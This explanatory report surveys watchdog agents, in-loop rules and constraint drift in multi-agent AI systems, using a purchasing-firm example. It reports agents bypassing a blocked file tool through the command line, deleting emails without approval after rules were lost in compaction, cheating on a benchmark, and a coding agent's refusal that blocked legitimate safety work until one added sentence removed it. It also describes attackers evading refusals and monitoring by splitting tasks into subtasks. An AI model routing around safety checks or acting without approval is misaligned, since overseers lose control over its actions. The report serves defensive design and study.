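# Watchdog agents and built-in safety constraints in multi-agent AI systems

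## Agents, constraints and watchdogs: the background

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, share resources or hand each other work. People who deploy such systems often combine built-in limits on each agent's behaviour with separate watchdog agents, which monitor the others and raise an alarm or step in when something looks wrong. Both safeguards have long been used in ordinary computing, but they are harder to get right with language-model agents, because an agent can reach the same goal by many routes that nobody specified beforehand.

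### What an agent is

A language model by itself only turns text into text. It becomes an agent once the software around it carries out what it writes and feeds the result back to it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the usual short definition of agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the software can call for the model, such as a web search, a database query or a payment form. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on automating engineering analysis, uses nearly the same wording and adds that the loop serves a goal.

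*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, splits the loop into three steps. The model plans how to advance the task, acts through a tool and observes the outcome, then repeats. A program called the harness runs the loop. It turns the model's output into real actions, and it can pause for a person's approval before taking one. This means a check can run after the model chooses an action but before the action happens.

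The model gets its information about the job from its context window, which is the text it receives at each step. A spending limit that appears neither in that text nor in the model's training has no effect on the model's output.

### When several agents make a system

Running ten agents side by side does not yet make a multi-agent system. For Reid and colleagues the test is whether the agents can affect what the others do or know, and any channel will do: a message, a call from one program to another, a file that two agents both edit. Ten copies of one agent, each tidying a folder of its own, fail the test. Two copies that write to the same spreadsheet pass it, even if they never exchange a word. (Copies count as separate agents because each has its own context.)

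Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to arrange agents and recommends that most people start with an orchestrator and subagents. In this arrangement, a lead agent plans the work, assigns pieces of it and assembles the results. Anthropic's own research tool works this way. The lead agent starts three to five subagents at a time, each searches with a fresh context window, and another agent matches the claims in the final text to their sources. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a lone Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal research test. Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat. A more important problem for safety is that subagents can share what they learn only through the lead agent, and after several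 handoffs the summaries tend to lose details, which can include a spending limit.

Other arrangements are less hierarchical. In a team of peers, long-lived agents claim tasks from a common queue, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, teammates can message each other directly. Agents can also work without a coordinator, using a shared board that all of them read and write. The others can keep working if one agent stops. The typical failure is a loop in which one agent posts a finding and a second responds, and the two keep replying to each other until they use up their budget without settling anything.

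Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a fairly large trial of agents sharing a message board. The researchers gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine and told them all to find security holes in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each hole was real and new. One model's swarm of agents found 266 security holes.

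Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that hardly any were deliberately connecting agents, apart from coding tools that start their own helpers. In November, however, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database and layered safety controls.

### Four purchasing agents and one rule

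Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to four agents. The planner works out what the firm needs, the supplier researcher collects offers, the ordering agent places orders, and the payments agent pays the invoices. The only rule is that a human must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros.

The division of labour follows an old practice in human organisations, separation of duties, which prevents anyone from both starting and approving a consequential action. Reid and colleagues recommend applying it to agents. It only helps if the second party checks the request. Agents tend to treat requests from other agents as already authorised, and a payments agent that does this adds a step to the process without adding a safeguard.

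A trace is the record of a run and should include everything that happens in it. For a single agent, it holds the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their results, and, where available, its written reasoning. A trace of the whole system combines these records and adds the messages between agents. If the planner asks for a laser cutter and the best offer is 7,200 euros, the system's trace would contain the planner's request, the researcher's searches and quotes, the message passing on the chosen offer, the order with its amount, any approval and the payment.

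Traces were first useful for debugging. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor choice of sources or a broken tool until they recorded full traces. A watchdog relies on the trace even more, since it may have no other evidence. If the manager approves the laser cutter by phone and nobody logs the call, the purchase looks like a violation. If the supplier uses its own agent, the firm sees only the messages that agent sends.

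### Who runs the check?

An embedded constraint is a limit on behaviour that is built into the agent itself. Developers can add it by training the model, writing it into the instructions, or putting a check in the agent's loop. In the purchasing firm, it might be a sentence in the ordering agent's instructions, or a few lines of code that block any order above 5,000 euros without an approval number.

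A watchdog agent is a separate program or model that observes other agents and flags or stops what looks wrong. The firm's watchdog would hold its own copy of the rule, read the traffic of all four agents, and might be able to freeze a payment. Papers also use the names sentinel, guardian, guard and arbiter, but not always for the same job. The arbiter in the security trial, for example, judged quality rather than safety.

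Because these checks go by so many names, it is clearer to sort them by whether they are run by the agent being checked or by something it cannot alter. The sentence in the instructions clearly belongs to the first group, because the model that is trying to place the order also interprets the sentence. Code in the loop is harder to classify, because an ordering agent that can edit files and run commands may be able to edit the check too. Running the same code on a machine where the agent has no write access gives the check much of a watchdog's independence, although it still covers only one agent's activity.

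*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) is a recent design that combines both layers. Inside each agent's loop, it intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and replies before they take effect. For the system layer above, the developer lists which agents may contact which and writes a charter for each agent, stating its role, the messages it may accept and send, and its permitted capabilities. Ordinary code checks everything it can, such as routes and message formats, and a language model judges the content. Each check can allow the event, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, pause for the user's confirmation, or block the event. If two checks disagree, the stricter outcome applies. In the purchasing firm, code could stop the supplier researcher from messaging the payments agent directly, and the 7,200-euro order would pause for confirmation.

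A separate model, Gemma-4-26B, does the auditing here, so even the checks inside the loop do not rely on the working agent's own judgement. On six benchmarks, the combination cut the success rate of attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on which model drove the agents. Those figures cover deliberate attacks, such as instructions an outsider hides in a web page. For these results, Kachuee and colleagues state that they assume the software connecting the agents is trustworthy.

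Permissions can prevent an agent from altering a watchdog's findings. Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed common format in which agents report their state, a sentinel can mark an agent as suspect, and the agent cannot clear the mark. If the coordinator sets the mark, only the coordinator or a human operator can lift it. A watchdog can also gain independence by running outside the application it observes. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions safety controls actually check, mentions a tool called AgentSight that intercepts a model's traffic and operating system events from outside the application. If an agent tampered with its own log, AgentSight's record would remain intact unless the agent had also gained control of the operating system.

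### Four numbers for a watchdog

An independent watchdog can still judge poorly. Many watchdogs produce a score and leave a person to choose the threshold. The guardian agent in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent safety, keeps a numbered log of each agent's messages, rereads the log whenever a new message arrives, and returns a suspicion score. A score past the threshold counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold lets the guardian catch more bad behaviour but also makes it stop more harmless work.

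It may seem odd that a watchdog could get the purchasing rule wrong, given that comparing an amount with 5,000 is trivial. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as one purchase, and what counts as approval. Say the firm makes 1,000 purchases in a year, with these (invented) results:

| | Breaks the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
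| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of bad cases that the watchdog flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad (16 of 65, or about 25%). The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad (20 of 1,000, or 2%).

People often confuse the first and third of these. This watchdog catches four in five violations, but three in four of its alarms are false, largely because violations are rare.

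### Where the idea comes from

The name comes from the watchdog timer, a countdown circuit, often on a separate chip, that a healthy computer restarts at regular intervals. If the computer hangs, the countdown runs out and the timer forces a reboot or switches the machine into a safe state, which is useful on a space probe that nobody can reach. The heartbeats that agents send under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* do a similar job. But a basic timer detects only silence, so it misses a program that does the wrong thing while still restarting the countdown on time. Runtime verification, a field that took its name from a 2001 workshop, also checks what the program does. An engineer states a property in a formal language, software turns the statement into a monitor, and the monitor reads events from the running program and reports whether the property holds. One such property could be the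 purchasing rule that any payment above 5,000 euros needs a prior approval for the same order. The method's great attraction is that it doesn't require a model of the whole program, but in its basic form it checks only the runs it observes, and somebody has to be able to state the property formally.

Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley (2018), in *Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems*, proposed making the watchdog itself an AI. They were concerned that no test before release can settle how a machine will behave if it keeps learning afterwards. Each watchdog treats the machine as a black box and checks its actions against two sets of limits. Hard limits include a car's top speed in a school zone, while soft limits, such as a comfortable turning rate, may be broken in an emergency. The watchdog can shut the gate through which the machine's actions reach the world. It can also test the machine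 on invented scenarios, with the controls disconnected, to find out what would make it misbehave. Checking an action takes little computation, but finding the inputs that lead to a forbidden one can be intractable, so a swarm of watchdogs shares the search. The abstract describes humans shepherding this swarm, but in the detailed design the shepherd is another AI, though human supervision of it may be unavoidable in some settings. The paper contains no experiments. Abbass and colleagues also gave a warning that is still relevant, that long chains of harmless actions can add up to harm, as with two orders of 4,000 euros for halves of the same machine. They had no easy fix, because the combinations a watchdog would have to consider multiply too fast and a human supervisor cannot keep pace with the machines.

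## Safety constraints placed inside each agent

Researchers designed constraints for software agents decades before language models could drive them. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program could follow something like Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. One of their examples is a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. The agent does this by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up, because the order didn't forbid it.

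They proposed two kinds of constraint. A *dont-disturb* constraint forbids any action that would make a given condition false. For the disk, the condition is that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape, so the agent may delete a file only after archiving it. A *restore* constraint requires the agent to undo certain changes before it finishes. For instance, the agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterward. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, so the agent must refuse a task that it cannot do safely, but the goal takes priority over a restore constraint if the two conflict. In the purchasing firm, the ban on unapproved purchases above 5,000 euros would be a dont-disturb constraint, and the requirement to cancel the supplier researcher's reservations with losing bidders would be a restore constraint.

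Both definitions compare later states of the world with W₀, the state when the agent received its order. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that held in W₀ also holds in every Wⱼ, the state after the agent's j-th action. Restore(C) requires this only of the final state. The agent therefore doesn't have to repair violations that already existed, and no set of dont-disturb constraints can contradict itself, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

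Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it tests the action's effects against each constraint, which takes little computation. If an effect threatens a constraint, the planner can sometimes avoid the circumstances that produce the effect or make it harmless, for example by copying a file to tape first. Otherwise, it drops the action and looks for another. This method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions holds for a purchasing agent, because suppliers change prices, colleagues place orders, and web forms fail halfway.

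Weld and Etzioni built their constraints into the planning algorithm. A language-model agent has no such algorithm to edit, so developers put constraints in one or more of four other places: the model's training, its written instructions, a self-check before the agent acts, and code in the agent's loop that enforces a rule.

### Training and written instructions

Training can make a model generally reluctant to do certain kinds of things. It is poorly suited to a rule like the 5,000-euro limit, because the model's developer does not know the firm, and a firm that trained its own copy would have to retrain it whenever the limit changed.

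Trained reluctance also varies with the type of request. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested a coding agent on 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. The agent ran no code for the 30 requests to delete sensitive files, and ran code for only 5 of the 30 requests to read them. But it ran code for 26 of the 30 requests to crawl a risky website and for all 30 requests for biased code.

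The same model can also behave differently inside different agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether one model, gpt-6.1-sol, would contact an internal network address when run inside three programming agents. The model did so in five of five runs inside OpenAI's Codex CLI, in one of five inside Google's Gemini CLI, and in none inside Claude Code. The likely cause is that each product supplies different instructions and tools, though the paper did not separate these factors.

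A single sentence can remove a refusal. As part of a safety test in *AgentGuard*, Chen and Cong (2025) asked a coding agent to list dangerous ways of combining its own tools, and it refused. The underlying model, ChatGPT 4o, did not refuse when they asked it directly, so they suspected that the role assigned in the agent's instructions was the cause. They added a sentence giving the agent a second role, as a helpful expert in the task, and it complied. The refusal had been blocking legitimate safety work, which is one drawback of a broad disposition to refuse.

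Written instructions can express anything a sentence can, including exceptions and reasons, and they add only a few tokens to each step. But they reach the model in the same stream of text as web pages, supplier emails and tool results, and Li and colleagues argue that any of that text can override them, however carefully they are worded.

A rule can also vanish from the context window. When the text nears the window's limit, the software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user approved. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the constraint.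 Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number to 13, so the agent still broke the rule fairly often even when it was in the context.

In the same paper's larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries kept 81% in 44 real coding sessions, but that figure includes descriptions of the product the user wanted. Summaries dropped 6.2% of those descriptions, compared with 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. A plausible reason is that an agent can recover what it is building by rereading its own files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

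The losses add up over a long job. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found about one rule missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Models differed a great deal: GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. Asking the summariser to be careful is not enough, since *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports losses over repeated compaction even with an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. A better remedy is to store the constraints separately and attach them to each new summary, which preserved over 90% of them in the tests of *Lost in Context Compaction*. (Handing work from agent to agent can wear rules away too, a process called constraint drift.)

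But forgetting doesn't explain every violation. In Salle and colleagues' runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context.

### Asking the agent to check itself

A developer can also make the agent review each action before taking it. The ordering agent might have to check whether the order needs approval and whether anything about the supplier looks odd. A self-check can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it requires an extra model call and adds some delay.

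A self-check's weakness is that the same model produces both the action and the verdict, usually from the same text. If the model has accepted a forged email saying that the manager approved the laser cutter, its review will probably accept the email too. Even a correct verdict may have no effect. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 logged executions, models stated that a claim was forged and then acted on it in the same response. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stopped once they detected the forgery. A firm would therefore have to retest the self-check whenever it changed models.

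### Rules in the loop: AgentSpec

The fourth option takes the decision away from the model. AgentSpec, the system that Wang, Poskitt and Sun built, is a small language for writing rules that ordinary code enforces while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must all be true) and a response. The purchasing rule would look like this:

```
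rule @approve_large_purchase
trigger
    PlaceOrder
check
    amount_above(5000)
    !has_human_approval
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the ordering agent's model proposes to buy the 7,200-euro laser cutter. AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, and intercepts the proposal before the order goes out. The event matches the trigger, so AgentSpec checks the two conditions. The amount is above 5,000 and the order has no approval on record, so the agent pauses and asks a human. If the human agrees, the order goes ahead. Otherwise, the run ends. For a 900-euro printer, the first condition is false, so the rule does nothing.

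Besides asking a human, a rule can stop the agent, carry out a fixed action such as filing an approval request, or make the model reconsider. Rules can also fire when the agent finishes or when something in its environment changes.

Somebody has to program each condition, for example as a short Python function. The function can read the user's request and the run so far, so `amount_above` could add up related orders and catch an agent that splits the purchase of a machine into two orders of 4,000 euros each. It would miss the second order if a different agent placed it. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people can rely on AI systems, states that, in general, a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls and can decide only on information it observes. For example, the rule can hold back an order but can't stop a supplier from charging more than the quote.

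Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on the risky coding instructions. They report that the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but those programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for. The rules caught 91% of the remaining programs. Most of the misses among these involved side-channel vulnerabilities (code that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its timing), where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let about one in six through as harmless. The results probably overstate the rules' effectiveness somewhat, because the researchers wrote the rules from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks.

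In a simulated household, an agent without safety rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a given category, such as tasks likely to break something. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds in runs that lasted many seconds.

Writing the rules takes the most work. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them instead, they caught 87% of the risky code, but they tended to follow the examples too closely, protecting only the files that the examples named. For the household agent, o1 responded to a vague warning about pouring liquids by banning all pouring, which would prevent the agent from watering houseplants.

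Developers must also decide what happens if a rule crashes. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system that runs its rules before and after each tool call, outside the agent. It logs a crashed rule and skips it while the others continue, so that one bug can't disable the whole layer. The agent keeps working, but an action that only the crashed rule would have stopped can go through. For a payment rule, blocking everything until somebody fixes the bug seems safer.

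Perhaps more often, a rule fails because the agent takes a route that the trigger doesn't cover. If the ordering agent can fill in a supplier's web form with a general browser tool, `PlaceOrder` never occurs. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the boundary of the agent's isolated environment, points out that checks tied to a list of tools can't themselves guarantee full coverage, because coverage depends on how somebody set the system up. Li and colleagues observed this gap in Gemini CLI, where the file tool blocks writes outside the project folder but the command line allows them. In all five runs the agent wrote the forbidden file through the command line, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

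### Estimating risk in advance: ProbGuard

An AgentSpec rule responds to the agent's current action, but some dangers build up over many steps that are each harmless on their own. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that puts a pot on the stove and then receives another errand. A rule forbids it to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, but by the time the robot breaks the rule, the best moment to turn back has passed.

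ProbGuard estimates how likely the agent is to stay safe given its current situation. Before it can do this, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, which leaves out everything else about the situation. The expert also marks the unsafe states and rules out impossible combinations and transitions.

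The software then counts how often each state led to each other state in records of past runs. It uses these counts to estimate the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 recorded steps, and 31 of those led to a state with the stove on, a probability of about 17%. Because a rare transition may be missing from a small sample, ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every possible transition. If nᵢⱼ is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number observed from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i, the estimate is (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

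While the agent runs, ProbGuard identifies the current state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. A higher θ makes ProbGuard stricter.

In this example with invented numbers, two conditions are tracked for an order above 5,000 euros: a human has approved it, and the firm has paid for it without approval. Both can't be true at once, so there are three states: waiting (neither is true), approved and breach. Suppose that approved and breach are final, and that past runs contain 47 steps from the waiting state.

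| From waiting to | Observed | After adding one | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 20 | 21 | 0.42 |
| Approved | 24 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Breach | 3 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Total | 47 | 50 | 1.00 |

Let x be the probability that a waiting order never ends in a breach. At the next step, a human approves the order with probability 0.50, making it permanently safe, and it keeps waiting with probability 0.42, facing the same odds again. So x = 0.50 + 0.42x, which gives x = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 0.86. The risk of a breach is only 8% at the next step, but 14% eventually. The monitor steps in if θ is 0.9 and lets the agent carry on if θ is 0.8.

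The example also shows a weakness in the chain, which treats an order that has waited one step exactly like one that has waited thirty, although an agent might be more likely to push the second one through. The ProbGuard paper acknowledges that a poor choice of conditions can bias the estimates in this way, and that its mathematical guarantees do not cover such errors.

The first test of ProbGuard used Apollo, a self-driving system without a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives. Its earliest warning at that setting came 15.84 seconds before the violation, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second before. The paper also reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but only at θ = 0.7, where the false-positive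 rate was 100%, so those warnings aren't useful.

The household test used an agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or sent it a warning and let it plan again. The warning included the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
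| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn and replan | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the work. Warning the agent allowed it to complete about as many tasks as stopping it at θ = 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. However, the warning is only text, so like a written instruction, it works only if the model follows it.

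ProbGuard built each model from only 30 recorded runs. By the paper's own calculation, it would need at least 185 to formally guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. For the firm, ProbGuard therefore suits routine work that leaves plenty of records better than a new kind of purchase. It adds little delay, taking under 50 milliseconds per decision in the household tests when the software had computed the probabilities in advance.

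### Finding constraints that nobody thought of: AgentGuard

AgentSpec and ProbGuard both need someone to specify what is unsafe. That is hard when the danger comes from a combination of tools. In the purchasing firm, changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are each routine, but paying the supplier right after changing its bank details is a classic pattern of fraud.

Chen and Cong's AgentGuard gives the job of finding such sequences to the agent's own orchestrator, which here means the model that chooses the tools. They reason that it already has a description of every tool, produces realistic plans and has permission to carry them out. The process has four phases:

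1. The orchestrator lists its tools and proposes sequences that would break a security principle.
2. It turns each proposal into a test, with a way of detecting the harm, and runs the test in a controlled environment.
3. For each sequence that does cause harm, a second agent works out the cause and writes a constraint to block it.
4. The orchestrator repeats the test with the constraint in force, and AgentGuard keeps the constraint if the harm no longer occurs.

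The third and fourth phases produced few usable results. Chen and Cong built the prototype at a hackathon and tried it on one coding agent, Aider, with ChatGPT 4o as the model. The orchestrator's model also wrote the constraints, because they had no time to build the second agent. The constraints were rules for SELinux, a part of Linux that controls which programs may touch which files. The first two phases went fairly well once they stopped the model from inventing tools it didn't have. But many of the rules referred to file labels that did not exist, and only a very few worked. Newer models would probably write better rules, but AgentGuard also assumes that the orchestrator is honest and uncompromised and will report the dangerous sequences it can find, so it would not catch an orchestrator that hid some of them.

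The agent helps discover the constraint, but the operating system enforces it, so the agent does not control whether the constraint applies.

### Is a check under the agent's own authority a safeguard?

Some critics hold that a safeguard has to be outside the agent to deserve the name. Roval AI's *Guardian agents*, a vendor's article in favour of external governance, quotes a paper of March 2026 as saying that filters and self-critique inside an agent "operate under the agent's own authority". The argument that follows from this has three premises:

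- A safeguard must work when the agent's behaviour has gone wrong.
- An agent can alter, skip or overrule a check that runs under its own authority.
- An agent whose behaviour has gone wrong may do any of these things.

If all three are true, the check can fail in exactly the cases that it exists for.

The first premise comes from computer security, where a reference monitor (a component that decides every request for access) must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering, and verifiable. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of these three requirements.

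For code in the loop, whether the second premise holds depends on the installation, but it does hold for some popular products. All three programming agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files in the permissive "bypass" mode, though the researchers did not check whether the changes took effect. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which presents a check of this kind, acknowledges that nothing protects the check from the agent it governs. The system's signed log would reveal later changes to the record, but it would not stop the agent from switching off the check.

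The usual reply is that most failures are mistakes, and a mistaken agent isn't trying to get around its constraints, so a constraint it could bypass can still prevent harm. The email agent whose instruction was lost in a summary wasn't trying to defeat a check, and a few lines of code in front of the delete tool would have stopped it. ProbGuard's warnings cut unsafe household runs by about two thirds, although the agent was free to ignore them.

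The evidence that mistakes are the majority is indirect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) traces every public incident in its collection, including the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025, to settings that allowed any action the user had not restricted. If that is right, the typical problem was a missing limit, and even a check the agent could have switched off might have helped. But the collection was compiled no later than May 2026, and incidents that become public may not be typical.

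The reply also distinguishes too sharply between making a mistake and getting round a rule. When Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the agent from writing the file, the agent used the command line instead. It didn't need hostile intent to do this, only a task to finish and another tool that worked. Developers train agents to be persistent, which is useful when a web page fails to load but harmful when the obstacle is a safety rule. More capable agents will presumably find more ways round such rules.

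So the argument holds against relying on an internal check alone, but the check is still useful when the fault behind the bad action doesn't also disable it. If the ordering agent accepts a forged approval, its self-check will probably accept it too. A condition in code that looks up the approval number in the manager's own records will catch the forgery, even if that code runs in the agent's loop. The firm also needs a safeguard the agent can't reach, in case the agent looks for a way around the check or an outsider takes control of it. The firm could keep the AgentSpec rule to catch ordinary errors, and hold the payment credentials in a separate service that releases money only after looking up the approval itself.

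## Why well-behaved agents can form an unsafe group

Suppose the purchasing firm runs its ordering agent under the AgentSpec rule and has a separate service hold the payment credentials. The firm now runs two copies of the agent. The planner needs six workstations at 1,000 euros each and, to save time, gives half the list to each copy. Each copy orders three workstations for 3,000 euros, which is below the 5,000-euro limit, so the rule in its loop doesn't stop the order. The payment service receives two invoices, each too small to need approval, and pays both, so the firm spends 6,000 euros without any human approving the purchase.

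Nobody was trying to get around the limit. The planner split the list for speed, and neither copy knew about the other's order, so even a rule that adds up an agent's related orders would have missed the total. Researchers describe such cases by saying that safety does not compose, meaning that a group can break a constraint that each of its agents keeps.

The firm could lower each copy's limit to 2,500 euros, so that the two together can't spend more than 5,000. But with ten copies, each limit falls to 500 euros, and the manager has to approve many routine purchases, such as office chairs. Dividing the limit works when it applies to a total, but many constraints can't be divided this way.

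### Dangers that need two agents

Some dangers come from a combination of abilities, as with the bank-details fraud that AgentGuard might look for. If one agent can edit supplier records and another can pay invoices, the two can together divert money to a new account, though neither could do so alone.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this pattern into a theorem. The model contains a set of capabilities and a list of rules of the form "whoever has all of these can also get that". The closure of a set, written cl, is everything reachable from it by applying the rules repeatedly. Here there is one rule, {edit, pay} → divert, so:

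- cl({edit}) = {edit}
- cl({pay}) = {pay}
- cl({edit, pay}) = {edit, pay, divert}

The proof consists of an example in which two agents are each safe alone but unsafe together. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of problem for decades, and presents the contribution as a precise version for AI agents. Of 900 recorded runs from two public tool-use benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several prerequisites at once. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary work, though the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to unsafe outcomes.

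The theorem also suggests checking a group by pooling all the agents' capabilities and computing the closure of the pool. A computer can do this quickly, but somebody must already have listed the combinations that matter.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) is more pessimistic. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but is still intractable in general. The same limits apply to a group treated as a single unit, since it is in effect one bigger agent. These results rule out a universal test that could certify any group before it starts work. They describe the worst case, though, and a firm with four agents and one rule may have a much easier problem.

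Attackers have already exploited the gap deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the group got past both the refusals and the monitoring by having Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passing these to other Claude agents.

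### Constraint drift

Both ordering agents had the full rule, but after several handoffs an agent may no longer have it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) defines constraint drift as the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" over the course of a run. A constraint has this force if it is available when the agent acts, it is tied to the authority behind the action, software can check it against the action's effect, and somebody can later reconstruct why the action went ahead. A rule can appear in both the first prompt and the final report without having constrained any of the actions in between.

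They distinguish five overlapping modes. The examples here are invented:

| Mode | Where the constraint weakens | In the purchasing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | Summaries and stored notes | "Approval above 5,000 euros" becomes "approval for big orders" |
| Authority drift | Delegation | An agent asked to compare suppliers signs a contract with one |
| Information-flow drift | Messages and tool calls | The firm's maximum price ends up in a query to a supplier |
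| Accountability drift | Logs | The log shows a payment but not the approval behind it |
| Utility-induced drift | Training and optimisation | Agents that skip approval finish sooner, so training favours them |

The proposed remedy, Constraint State Governance, stores the rules as data outside the conversation. Each rule becomes a token containing a fingerprint of its wording, a condition that code can evaluate, and its scope, priority, expiry and version. A cryptographic signature reveals any later change to the token. A governance layer stores the active tokens along with permissions, remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and a log. It sends the agents a signed digest, a short code that changes whenever any of this changes.

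An agent that receives delegated work also receives a permit, which names the task, the scope, the budget, the expiry and the authority it came from. Before any critical action, such as a payment or a file deletion, the governance layer does the following:

1. It works out what the action would change or disclose.
2. It checks that the agent's digest is current, so that nobody acts on an old version of the rules.
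3. It checks that the permit is valid and covers the action.
4. It checks that no sensitive data would cross a forbidden channel.
5. It evaluates every active rule and looks for the required evidence, such as an approval number.
6. It allows or blocks the action and logs the decision, with each log entry linked to the one before.

This could catch the split workstation order. Suppose both ordering agents share a budget of 5,000 euros for unapproved spending on this purchase. The first order leaves 2,000 euros, so the second fails the check and goes to a human. If both agents submit at the same moment, the first order changes the log and therefore its digest, so the second agent has to try again with the current digest.

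The evidence covers only part of this design. Li, Ma and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, and measured how many leaked through each channel:

| | Final output | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final output | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
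| Check on every channel | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

In the middle row, the output looked clean while two thirds of the runs were still leaking internally, which is a good reason not to judge a system by its final answer. Checking every channel doesn't have to ruin the work. The strictest redaction policy removed all the permitted information from the outputs, but a more balanced one kept all of it and let forbidden information through in under 2% of the test.

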